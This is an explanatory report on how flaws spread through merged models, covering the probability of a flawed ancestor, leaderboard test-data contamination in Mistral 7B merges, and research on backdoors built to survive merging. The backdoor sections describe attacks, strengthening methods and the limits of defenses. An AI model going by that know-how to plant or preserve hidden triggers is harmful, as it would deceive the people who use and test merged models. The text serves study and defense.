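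### Eight fine-tunes in three rounds

Merging two fine-tunes gives a model with two fine-tunes in its ancestry. Merging two such merges, if they have no fine-tune in common, brings the number to four, and a third round brings it to eight. Now assume that each fine-tune has a probability p of being flawed, independently of the others. The chance that a merge with n distinct fine-tunes in its ancestry has at least one flawed ancestor is

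1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 8, this is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 14.9 percent. The 2 percent is an illustration, not an estimate.

| Rounds of pairwise merging | Distinct fine-tunes | Share of each, equal weights | Chance of at least one flawed ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.3% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 47.6% |

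The chance of a flaw somewhere in a model's ancestry depends on the number of separate training runs in that ancestry, whatever the shape of the graph. A model at the end of eight successive fine-tunes, each by a different author, would also have a 14.9 percent chance. Successive fine-tuning takes eight generations to accumulate eight training runs, but pairwise merging takes only three rounds after the first generation.

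Shared ancestors lower the chance of a flawed ancestor because each fine-tune counts only once, however many paths lead from it. Suppose four people each merge the same popular fine-tune, P, with a different partner, and two further rounds combine the four results. The final model has five distinct fine-tunes in its ancestry instead of eight, and that chance falls to 9.6 percent. However, half of the final mixture comes from P, so a flaw in P would enter at a much higher share than a flaw in any of the eight fine-tunes in the earlier case. Likewise, in the example family, M3 has three fine-tunes in its ancestry, the same number as M2, because M1 added no new ones.

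### Choosing parents by score

The calculation also assumes that flawed fine-tunes are as likely as sound ones to become parents. That may be reasonable for a backdoor, but not for training on test data, which raises benchmark scores and so makes a model more likely to be chosen. Labonne himself suspected that YamshadowExperiment28-7B overfit the leaderboard, because he found mathematical and reasoning problems that it failed.

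A small change in the odds of selection makes a large difference after several rounds. If 2 percent of fine-tunes are contaminated, but contaminated ones are five times as likely to reach the pool from which people choose parents, they make up 9.3 percent of the pool (0.10 divided by 0.10 + 0.98). A merge of eight fine-tunes from the pool then has a 54 percent chance of having at least one contaminated parent, compared with 14.9 percent without selection. The factor of five is invented, and finding the real one would require tests of highly ranked models.

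An attacker could use the same mechanism to spread a flaw that doesn't raise scores. Training a backdoored fine-tune on benchmark questions would make people more likely to choose it as a parent, and the merged models would inherit the backdoor along with the high score.

### When many merges use the same parents

Labonne's program picked from only 20 models at a time. In kosti's sample of 110 of its merges, one model, StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, was the base 14 times, and the five most frequent bases accounted for 47 merges. These counts cover only bases, so some of the models may have been parents even more often. Judging by its name, StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp was probably a merge too.

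When merges draw on a small pool of fine-tunes, one flaw can reach many merges at once, even if each merge is no more likely to have a flawed ancestor. Suppose 2 percent of fine-tunes are flawed and 100 merges each have eight distinct fine-tunes in their ancestry. If the merges draw on thousands of fine-tunes, about 15 merges will be exposed, mostly to different flaws. If they all draw at random from the same 20 fine-tunes, the average is still about 15, but there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 20 is flawed and no merge is exposed. If exactly one of the 20 is flawed, each merge has an 8 in 20 chance of including it, so about 40 merges are exposed to the same flaw.

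Researchers have studied this kind of dependence as "monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warned that if nearly all systems in a field build on one or a few base models, a bias in those models could cause failures across the whole field. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to weaknesses an attacker can exploit. It focuses on the risk that when smaller "student" models learn to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, they all inherit its defects. Merging can spread defects in a similar way through the weights, and it makes popular fine-tunes another component that many models share.

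Concentration also makes checking easier. In the example with 20 fine-tunes, testing those 20 would cover the fine-tuned ancestors of all 100 merges.

### Whether smaller shares cancel the wider exposure

This wider exposure may not matter, because each fine-tune's share of a merge shrinks as the number of fine-tunes in its ancestry grows. With equal weights, each of eight fine-tunes has a one-eighth share. If 2 percent of fine-tunes are flawed, the expected share of flawed material in the merge is 8 × ⅛ × 2 percent, or 2 percent, the same as for a single fine-tune. Merging spreads the same amount of flawed material over more models, at a lower concentration.

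The dispute is then about s, the probability that a flaw still works at a reduced share. If flaws survive or disappear independently, the chance that the merge is affected by at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.02s)⁸.

| Survival probability of a flaw at a share of one eighth | Chance that the merge is affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.25 | 3.9% |
| 0.125 | 2.0% |

If a flaw's chance of surviving the merge falls in proportion to its parent's share of the merge, to one in eight, the merge is no more likely to be affected than a single fine-tune. If flaws survive more often than that, merging increases the number of affected models, and if they survive less often, it reduces the number. Survival rates can differ between a backdoor, lost safety training and contamination, and between merge methods, so each needs its own experiments.

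A flawed parent's share may not shrink as more models are merged. When people merge relatives, as in the chain that averages its two latest members, F1's share settles at one third instead of falling toward zero. Task arithmetic can also add each parent's changes without scaling them down. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, combined up to twelve public fine-tunes of one base model and added every task vector at full size. A flawed parent then contributes its whole change to a merge of twelve, as it would to a merge of two. If each fine-tune has an independent 2 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one of twelve is flawed is 21.5 percent. The other eleven changes may still interfere with the flaw, so it may not survive the merge.

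### Descendants and users

A flawed model with a thousand descendants may reach fewer people than one with ten, because many Hub models have hardly any users. The 419 declared children in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had 22,963 downloads in total, an average of 55 each. The flagged sentiment classifier mentioned earlier had more than 655,000 downloads, while its 24 children had 11,925 in total, so a search limited to its descendants would miss most of the downloads.

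Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with at least one child, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. Quantized copies account for part of this. *Darwin Family* (2026), a set of language models made by evolutionary merging, had about 96,600 downloads by 22 April 2026, but only about 33,000 were of the official files. The rest were of versions prepared by other people, mostly quantized copies. If the developers corrected a flaw in a Darwin model's official files, the versions behind most of these downloads would not change.

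Downloads are also an imperfect measure, because one person can download a model many times and a company can serve thousands of users from one download. Horwitz and colleagues measure a model's influence by summing its downloads and those of its descendants, and describe the result as the number of downloads that the model causally affected. This overstates influence for merges, because a merge with 1,000 downloads adds 1,000 to the total of every ancestor, whether that ancestor's share of the merge is 99 percent or 1 percent. The sum is better treated as an upper limit on the downloads through which a flaw could have spread.

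### Improvements spread as well

People merge models to combine their strengths, and the parent links that spread a flaw can also spread an improvement. Hitit and colleagues tested how much merging helps when the parents are assorted public fine-tunes, some trained for conflicting purposes. They used four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with twelve fine-tunes of each, and scored the merges on sixteen benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and the best individual parent. Its results improved as the number of parents rose, but its average gain was generally below 1 percent. TIES, another merging method, performed about as well as the base model.

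In earlier work, averaging weights made models more resistant to adversarial attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). A merge can therefore protect against a flaw as well as pass one on, and a parent with intact safety training may restore some of what another parent has lost.

These benefits are a good reason to merge, but they are little evidence about whether a merged model has hidden flaws. Developers measure benchmark scores before they publish a merge and discard the attempts that do badly, so improvements that raise scores have a good chance of spreading. A backdoor doesn't show up in scores, so a developer who isn't looking for it has no reason to discard the merge.

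A repair also spreads less easily than the original flaw. If F1's author publishes a version without the backdoor, M1, M2 and M3 keep their old weights. Someone has to rerun all three merges in order, which requires the recipes, the other parents and authors who are still willing to do it. Until then, people can go on using M3 as a parent.

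## Test-data contamination in merges of Mistral 7B

In the winter of 2023–24, test-data contamination spread through several generations of merged models descended from Mistral 7B, a base model by the French company Mistral AI. This is the best-documented case of a flaw spreading through merges, because model authors, users and Hugging Face staff traced the lineage publicly on the discussion pages of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most wrote under Hub usernames.

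### The leaderboard and its six benchmarks

Hugging Face ran the leaderboard, and an early version displayed four benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* By December 2023 it had six, and it ranked models by the plain average of their scores:

- ARC: school science questions
- HellaSwag: choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage
- MMLU: questions on academic and professional subjects
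- TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions
- Winogrande: working out which of two people or things a sentence refers to
- GSM8K: grade-school math word problems

The test questions and answers were public, so they could end up in training data. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* that this can happen during fine-tuning as well as base-model training. It is often accidental, because fine-tuning datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of examples from many sources.

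A model that gains 5 points on one of six benchmarks raises its average by 0.83 points, which was a lot at the top of the 7B category. According to a copy of the model card in tomasmcm's *una-cybertron-7b-v2*, the first version of una-cybertron led the category on 2 December 2023 with 69.43, and the second version led it on 5 December with 69.67.

### How TruthfulQA questions reached the training data

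Many authors improved their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers to the same prompt. Two popular DPO datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, contained prompts from TruthfulQA.

natolambert gave an early warning in the discussion *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, but it had no effect. He reported that Zephyr-7B-beta and a model his own team was building had trained on UltraFeedback. A maintainer of the leaderboard asked for a list of affected models with sources, and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

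The problem came up again in mid-December 2023, in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. The user HDiffusion looked through the leaderboard's top 20 and listed ten models that seemed to have a contaminated dataset somewhere in their history. Eight led back to a single fine-tune, LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, whose author had used Nectar. HDiffusion relied on memory for two of those eight because their model pages no longer existed.

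A maintainer, SaylorTwift, then tested models from the list and reported contamination with at least TruthfulQA. He said the team would flag the models and hide flagged models by default. One user asked what percentage of the training data came from TruthfulQA, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

### A false alarm about SOLAR

The other two models on the list were Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and meow, a fine-tune of it. HDiffusion had listed SOLAR because Upstage trained it on UltraFeedback. Another participant pointed out that Upstage had used a copy from which the Allen Institute for AI had removed the TruthfulQA prompts. HDiffusion added a note to both entries that the source model was trained on the cleaned version.

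The mistake had spread from parent to child as a real flaw would. A dataset's name is not enough to establish contamination, because copies can have different contents.

### From una-cybertron to NeuralBeagle14

rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* (2024), described a chain that earlier flagging had missed, and other participants extended it. The table lists its models in order of descent. The scores are leaderboard results for TruthfulQA, on which Mistral 7B itself scored 42.15.

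| Model | How its author made it | TruthfulQA | Evidence of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| una-cybertron-7b-v2 | Fine-tune of Mistral 7B | | Inferred from related versions; disputed by its author |
| MetaMath-Cybertron | Merge with MetaMath-Mistral-7B | | Inferred from lineage |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Merge with Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 55.94 | Inferred from lineage |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | DPO fine-tune | about 61 | Authors admitted using both datasets, but said they had removed duplicates |
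| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Merge with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | 63.54 | Inferred from lineage; accepted by its author |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | DPO fine-tune by the company Argilla | | Inferred from lineage |
| Beagle14-7B | Merge with UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 | 68.88 | Inferred from lineage; accepted by its author |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | DPO fine-tune | 69.93 | Inferred from lineage; accepted by its author |

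No participant in these discussions reported a positive contamination test for any of the eight models. All eight were exposed, but the only evidence that they were affected was indirect, such as unusually high scores.

The evidence is weakest at the start of the chain. The maintainers had flagged a third version of una-cybertron but never the second, and rishiraj argued that the two shared a dataset. Una-cybertron's author, fblgit, lists a version of UltraFeedback in the training data for the first release, *una-cybertron-7b-v1-fp16*.

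fblgit denied that his Cybertron models were contaminated. He did so in *[FLAG] fblgit/una-xaberius-34b-v1beta*, a dispute over a larger model of his, for which a maintainer had reported a 99 percent chance of contamination with GSM8K. fblgit ran the test on the model's ancestors and argued that the contamination came from them. Another participant put the result for those ancestors at about 95 percent. Some users then wanted the flag removed, or else applied to every model with the same base, while others replied that authors are responsible for checking the models they build on.

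A user named Q-bert made the next two models, both by slerp. *MetaMath-Cybertron* combines una-cybertron v2 with a math fine-tune, and the second merge added Starling. The leaderboard's results file for the second merge, linked from *MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling* (Q-bert, 2023), is dated 7 December 2023, two days after una-cybertron v2 took the lead.

The evidence is stronger for Marcoroni-7B-v3. In *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, its developers named UltraFeedback, Nectar and an Intel dataset as their training data, and said they had removed possible duplicates. A user named Phil337 doubted that DPO could add 5 points on TruthfulQA to a model that had already been through a lot of DPO, unless the new data included test questions. He later suggested another explanation, that fine-tuning a slerp merge makes a model rely less on what its base model learned, including the falsehoods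 that TruthfulQA tests for. The developers then deleted the model, and a maintainer closed the report without deciding whether the training data was contaminated.

Labonne, whose program merged random pairs of leading models, published Marcoro14-7B-slerp on 29 December (*Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, 2023). One parent was Marcoroni-7B-v3. EmbeddedLLM had made the other, *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1* (2023), by merging fourteen models and then merging the result with trinity-v1, a descendant of LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO. The card for EmbeddedLLM's model had a notice dated 19 December, ten days before Labonne's merge, which named three of the model's ancestors as suspect and announced a rebuilt version without them.

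Marcoroni-7B-v3 is an ancestor of Marcoro14 by at least two paths. It is a direct parent, and it is also an ancestor through trinity-v1, because LeoScorpius was built from a merge that included it. The recipe for Marcoro14 varies the mixing weight by layer, but the average is about one half for each parent. Beagle14 has nearly the same recipe, with Argilla's fine-tune of Marcoro14 as one parent. The direct path alone therefore gives Marcoroni an ancestor share of about a half in Marcoro14 and a quarter in Beagle14 and NeuralBeagle14.

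Argilla's training step probably didn't add GSM8K questions. According to *distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, the company removed GSM8K training data from the dataset it used. Removing that data could not undo any contamination Marcoro14 had already inherited.

By 16 January 2024, *NeuralBeagle14-7B* (mlabonne, 2024) reported first place in the 7B category. The chain had gone through seven steps in the six weeks since una-cybertron v2 took the lead. On the same day, another user published *DareBeagle-7B* (2024), a slerp merge of NeuralBeagle14 with another of Labonne's models.

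EmbeddedLLM's attempted repair didn't last either. *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.3* left out models with possible TruthfulQA contamination, but the later *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.5* includes NeuralMarcoro14-7B. Judging by its name, that model is a fine-tune of Marcoro14. If so, the ancestors that EmbeddedLLM had removed came back through a different parent.

### Disputed test results

Even the positive tests were open to question. SaylorTwift's tool compared the probabilities that a model and a reference model gave to benchmark text. It gave trinity-v1 a TruthfulQA score of 0.96, where 1 would mean certain contamination. In *Discussion thread*, which Hugging Face had opened on such methods, one user spent a day trying to reproduce the 0.96 and never got above 0.75. Yeyito, who had built a public web page for running the test, got 0.35 with Mistral 7B as the reference and concluded that trinity-v1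 was no more contaminated than the average Mistral 7B model on the leaderboard.

The GSM8K results posed a different problem, because nearly every fine-tune of Mistral 7B scored high for contamination. When Yeyito used Llama 7B as the reference, Mistral 7B itself scored 0.91. Either the base model had seen the questions, or the score reflected something other than contamination, such as Llama's weakness at math. Sainz and colleagues' database, compiled in June 2024, includes five reports of test sets that may have contaminated Mistral, though such reports can rest on weak evidence.

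Another participant objected that the method's inventors had evaluated it on 200 contaminated and 200 uncontaminated examples, whereas in practice most would be uncontaminated. For example, if 50 of 1,000 models were contaminated, a test that flagged 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the rest would flag 45 contaminated models and 95 uncontaminated ones.

### Garrulus and Turdus

According to its model card, *UDKai_Garrulus*, from January 2024, is a version of NeuralMarcoro14-7B that its author "intentionally contaminated" with two epochs (complete passes through the data) of DPO on a slightly modified copy of Winogrande. By the author's account, it was the first 7B model with a leaderboard average above 75.

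A milder version, *udkai_Turdus*, followed after a single epoch of training. In *Turdus*, Hromada (2024) asked readers to consider its scores on the other five benchmarks before flagging it. Their average rose from 72.05 to 72.25, and ARC rose from 71.42 to 73.38. He took this as a sign that training on Winogrande's puzzles improves a more general skill. The evidence is thin, because GSM8K fell by 3 points, MMLU fell slightly, and a 0.2-point gain in the average is small enough to be chance. On Winogrande, the model scored 86.66, compared with 82.64 for Beagle14.

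Other developers soon used both Garrulus and Turdus in merges. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7B model ranked above NeuralBeagle14 appeared to be contaminated. His list included a merge of Garrulus called NexoNimbus-7B, a merge made from that model, and one account's successive merges with Turdus. Labonne wrote on NeuralBeagle14's model card that Turdus and one of its merges, Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge, were contaminated on purpose. This may be unfair to the merge's author, since the deliberate contamination was Hromada's.

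Disclosure on a model card did not stop the contamination from spreading. Some merge authors may not have read the cards, and others may have cared only about the scores. In *Report*, SimSim93 told the author of a Garrulus merge about the problem. The author agreed that the maintainers should flag it but didn't know how to ask them to.

### Flagging by hand

To report a model, a user had to open a discussion with "[FLAG]" and the model's name in the title, and explain the reason. A maintainer then checked the claim and added the model to a list in the leaderboard's code, with a link to the discussion. Habib's *flag model* makes one such addition. The entries around it include a merge that was one of the fourteen parents of EmbeddedLLM's model.

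The procedure had no step for finding a flagged model's descendants. SaylorTwift flagged the models that MichaelKarpe had named, but someone had to work out each model's lineage first. One volunteer in that discussion could post only once every 24 hours, because the site limited new accounts. A participant in the December discussion had suggested testing a few popular ancestors instead of every suspicious model, which would have required authors to declare their models' parents.

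A maintainer, clefourrier, replied to rishiraj that the leaderboard already rejected models without a model card or a license tag, but that the team had no good way to make submitters declare parent models or fine-tuning data. Each flag also took time away from other work, because the maintainers had to check every report individually.

The maintainers usually did not flag a model that its authors had already deleted, since it no longer appeared in the ranking. This was reasonable for a ranking, but it left Marcoroni-7B-v3 unflagged while models derived from it were still listed. Anyone who checked those models' ancestors against the list of flags would not have found Marcoroni-7B-v3 there.

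The records behind the flags were also incomplete. The user kno10 reported MistralTrix-v1 because the maintainers had flagged both parents of the merge it came from. CultriX, who made MistralTrix-v1, followed the link given for those flags and found a discussion whose text mentioned neither parent. In *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1*, clefourrier said that the maintainers might have linked the wrong page, or that someone might have edited the message.

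kno10 then reconstructed a path from MistralTrix through five ancestors to Nectar. The path has a weak link, because the merge's card names quantum-v0.01 as a parent, while the documented history belongs to a model called quantum-dpo-v0.1. Earlier, kno10 had wrongly accused MistralTrix of using a contaminated Intel dataset, which its published training code disproved.

### Whether the merges were better anyway

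Labonne accepted the criticism of his own models. He told rishiraj that he was embarrassed to have spread contaminated models and was rebuilding his merges from healthier parents. He thought the maintainers should flag all the models in question, including his. But he said the merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models too. He wanted them hidden from the default ranking, not removed from the Hub.

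Results on NeuralBeagle14's model card allow a rough check, because they compare it on a separate set of benchmarks with OpenChat-3.5-0106, which rishiraj regarded as free of contamination.

| Benchmark | NeuralBeagle14 | OpenChat-3.5-0106 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 46.06 | 44.17 | 1.89 |
| GPT4All | 76.77 | 73.72 | 3.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 70.32 | 52.53 | 17.79 |
| Bigbench | 47.86 | 44.40 | 3.46 |
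| Average | 60.25 | 53.71 | 6.54 |

TruthfulQA accounts for about two thirds of the lead. Without it, NeuralBeagle14 is ahead by 2.8 points on average. GPT4All shares some tests with the leaderboard, but AGIEval and Bigbench do not, and NeuralBeagle14 is ahead on both. Although the comparison covers only two models, it supports Labonne's claim that the merges had real strengths and suggests that the leaderboard greatly exaggerated them.

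Two users preferred go-bruins-v2.1.1, one of the flagged merges, for dialogue or fantasy games. clefourrier told one of them that contamination might not matter for that use, which has little to do with what the benchmarks measure. Phil337 found that merges had fewer blind spots than their parents, but estimated go-bruins' true average at about 66 instead of 75. He also wrote that it failed nearly all the hard questions that the much larger Mixtral could answer. His test was private, so nobody else could check these figures.

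Phil337 also believed that merging adds up the parents' inflated scores, so that two models with artificial gains of 1.5 points each would produce a merge with a gain of nearly 3. Linear averaging gives no reason to expect a full sum, and he did not run a controlled experiment to show one. He thought that ordinary merging and further fine-tuning inflated averages by 5 to 8 points without any cheating. fblgit instead concluded that Hugging Face should replace GSM8K and retest all the models rather than flag the top 50.

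### What happened to the leaderboard

Hugging Face began hiding merges by default, along with flagged models, and users had to clear a checkbox to see them. The filter could catch only merges that their authors had labeled as such, and it treated fine-tunes of merges inconsistently. Labonne's card directs readers to use "Show merges" to find Beagle14 but lists NeuralBeagle14 as first in its category, which suggests that the fine-tune stayed in the default view. However, clefourrier explained that MistralTrix, also a fine-tune of a merge, was missing from that view because it counted as a merge.

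In early January 2024, clefourrier expected to have an acceptable way of detecting contamination by the end of March at best. She said the team was also discussing private benchmarks and benchmarks that change over time. Hugging Face replaced the six benchmarks with a harder set in June 2024 and retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Some of the old results remain in use as research data. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC* contains the answers that 150 models from the leaderboard's first version gave to TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

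Researchers have since found another weakness in TruthfulQA. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6 percent on the benchmark's multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A model could therefore score high without being truthful or having seen the test data. The benchmark's creators responded with a corrected version in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. The models they compared scored about the same on both versions, so they considered past results likely to be valid.

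## Whether a flaw survives the merge

The chance that an exposed merge is also affected depends on where the flaw came from. It can come from one parent, as a planted backdoor does, from all the parents, if they inherited it from the same base model, or from the combination, when each parent passes its tests and the flaw appears only after merging. Lost safety training counts as a flaw from one parent, although the defect is something that parent lacks.

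### How a merge dilutes a flaw from one parent

Suppose that F1, the backdoored fine-tune in the example family, has learned something useful as well as the backdoor. Its task vector is then the sum of a clean part c₁ and a flawed part f, and its weights are

θ(F1) = θ₀ + c₁ + f

A merge multiplies F1's whole task vector by a mixing weight λ₁ and adds the weighted task vectors of the other parents:

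θ(merge) = θ₀ + [λ₁c₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ] + λ₁f

The square brackets hold the clean part of the merged task vector. The flawed part follows them, and its reduction from f to λ₁f is dilution. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi et al., 2024) analyzes backdoored merges with a formula of this kind, and *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu et al., 2026) also splits the merged task vector into a clean part and a backdoor part.

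The amount of dilution depends on the recipe. In a plain average of ten parents, λ₁ is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used task arithmetic with a fixed weight of 0.3, which keeps 30 percent of f however many parents there are. In the merges of twelve fine-tunes by Hitit and colleagues, every weight was 1, so there was no dilution. In a chain of linear merges, the weight on f is F1's ancestor share, which is 0.5 in M1, 0.25 in M2 and 0.375 in M3.

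A smaller change to the weights also means a smaller change inside the network. Zhu and colleagues build on a property called cross-task linearity. If a program averages two fine-tunes of one base, the features of the result (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) are close to the average of the two models' features. They derive a limit on the error for a mix with weights α and 1 − α:

error ≤ ½ α(1 − α) H ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

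H is the largest curvature of the features along the line between the two models. In an even mix, α(1 − α) is ¼, so the right side becomes (H/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², which has the same form as the earlier bound on the damage from averaging.

The features therefore shift roughly in proportion to λ₁, but the model's answer changes only when a different class gets the highest score. Suppose that on a picture with the attacker's trigger, the correct class leads the attacker's class by 3 points, and that the full backdoor gives the attacker's class 10 extra points. A merge then gives the wrong answer if 10λ₁ is more than 3, so λ₁ must be above 0.3. The backdoor works in M1, fails in M2 and works again in M3, because M3's other parent is M1. Finding no backdoor in M2 is therefore no reason to trust M3. In practice the correct class's lead varies between pictures, so the backdoor's success rate rises gradually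 with λ₁.

Task arithmetic can undo dilution. If two merges each contain f at a weight of 0.25, and someone adds both of their task vectors at full size, the new merge contains f at a weight of 0.5. With the same numbers as before, a test would find the backdoor in the new merge but in neither parent.

### Backdoors in merged image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP-type image classifiers, which match pictures with text descriptions. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of pictures with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Established backdoors had success rates near 100 percent in the fine-tuned model but below 20 percent after merging, which they attribute to the small merging weights. A backdoor designed for merging succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in the merged model. This attack needed only one compromised parent, and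 the attacker in their scenario did not know the other parents, the merging method or its weights.

The same kind of backdoor could affect skills that the merged model gained from its clean parents. In one example, the compromised parent classifies everyday objects, and the merged model mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign, although its knowledge of traffic signs came from another parent. A tester who checked only the compromised parent's subject would miss this.

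In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested different backdoors while keeping the backdoored model's share of the merge constant. They averaged ten fine-tunes of CLIP for the same task, one of them backdoored, with a weight of 0.1 each. They also developed a way to strengthen existing backdoors. The table gives the attack success rates after merging on two image datasets with 100 classes each.

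| Backdoor in one of ten parents | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, strengthened | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Designed for merging | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Designed for merging, strengthened | 97.2% | 99.99% |

The backdoored parent had the same 10 percent share in every row, yet the success rate ranged from almost nothing to almost 100 percent. A parent's share alone is therefore a poor guide to whether its backdoor has survived. Ordinary testing doesn't help either, because these merges were within 0.1 points of the accuracy of a merge with ten clean parents on clean pictures. The figures in the middle rows are less precise than they look. The CIFAR100 result for the backdoor designed for merging had a standard deviation of 12 points.

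These results suggest that whether each parent's smaller share of a merge makes up for the exposure to more parents depends on the kind of backdoor. If 2 percent of fine-tunes had a backdoor and people merged ten at a time, about 18 percent of the merges would have at least one backdoored parent. With ordinary backdoors, almost none of those merges would be affected, so merging would reduce the number of affected models. With the strongest kind, nearly all of them would be affected, about nine times the rate among single fine-tunes. Nobody knows how many of the backdoors on the Hub, if any, belong to each kind.

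Pawlak and colleagues trace the difference to the base model. They found that backdoors designed for merging have triggers that exploit weaknesses already in the base, and that these triggers kept some effect even when all the merged models were clean. An ordinary trigger had no effect unless a parent was backdoored. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the attack could not succeed through the base's weakness alone and also needed the compromised parent. Either way, the backdoor survives partly because all the parents share the base's weakness, which merging doesn't dilute.

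Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that results for image classifiers may not carry over to language models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Merge Hijacking, a 2025 attack on merged language models that also achieved high success rates. The weight of 0.1 is another limitation, because many merges on the Hub have two parents with about half the weight each. Ordinary backdoors should survive more often at that weight, since Pawlak and colleagues found that the success rate rose sharply as they added more of a backdoor to a clean model.

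The same arithmetic applies to what a parent memorized by training on test data, but there is much less evidence for this case. Nobody in the discussions about the Mistral 7B merges built the same merge with and without its contaminated parent, which would have shown how much of the inflated score carried over to the merge.

### Merging as a remedy for backdoors

If dilution weakens ordinary backdoors, people can use merging to clean up a suspect model. Arora and colleagues reported in 2024 that merging several backdoored models can cancel their backdoors, and called this a free lunch. In the first row of the table, merging with nine clean partners removed an ordinary backdoor almost completely, which is consistent with the idea. Pawlak and colleagues argue that their stronger backdoors show the limits of cleaning a model this way.

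Whether merging dilutes a flaw also depends on which models are combined. Merging a suspect model with popular related models may not dilute the flaw, because they can have it too.

A more direct approach is to subtract the backdoor from the merged weights, which a developer could do if f were known. Pawlak and colleagues tested a substitute for cases where f is unknown. The defender trains a backdoor with a known trigger, such as a white square, and subtracts the resulting weight change from the merge. This would work if different backdoors changed the weights in overlapping ways, and the researchers did find similarities between the changes.

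Subtraction had a modest effect. With the white square, it lowered the success rate of the backdoor designed for merging from 27.3 to 20.7 percent on CIFAR100 and from 84.0 to 66.8 percent on ImageNet100. Using a second known trigger lowered the rates slightly further, to 16.6 and 65.3 percent. Against the strengthened version, subtraction left success rates of at least 89 percent on CIFAR100 and above 99.8 percent on ImageNet100. Accuracy fell by less than half a point in these tests, except for some variants on ImageNet100, where it fell by up to 0.8 points. A merge whose trigger still works on two thirds of pictures is not safe to use, although Pawlak and colleagues call the defense effective.

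Zhu and colleagues think that direct editing of the weights is the wrong approach, because it is hard to separate the weights behind a backdoor from those behind useful skills. Their defense adds one more parent. The developer trains a repair model on some clean data and on examples whose features imitate those of triggered inputs, and then merges it with the suspect model:

θ(repaired) = θ₀ + (1 − α)τ(merge) + ατ(repair)

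With α = 0.4, a backdoor's weight drops from 0.1 in the suspect merge to 0.06. The useful skills also drop to 60 percent of their strength, so the repair model has to supply those skills as well as counteract the trigger. Zhu and colleagues train it to work across the whole range of α, so the result doesn't depend on finding one good setting. They report strong protection with little loss of normal performance, both for full fine-tunes and for adapters. The developer doesn't need to know which parent is compromised, but does need suitable data and a training run, which people who merge models usually want to avoid.

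### Safety training gets diluted too

Merging dilutes every change that only some of the parents have, so it can also remove part of a chat model's safety training.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested the simplest case by merging an instruct model (one trained to follow instructions and behave safely) with its own pretrained base. They varied the merge weight in steps of 0.1. They used Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B for the safety tests, which included ToxiGen, a measure of toxicity (higher is safer), and WMDP, a measure of knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm (lower is safer).

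| Weight of the instruct model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruct model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Mixing in 10 percent of the base model removed far more than 10 percent of the safety difference between the instruct and base models. Gemma lost 28.2 of the 43.2 points that separate the two, or about 65 percent, and Qwen lost slightly more than the whole difference. Gemma still followed instructions almost as well at the same setting. Its score on the IFEval benchmark fell only from 77.1 to 76.2 in the slerp version of the merge, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would miss the loss of safety.

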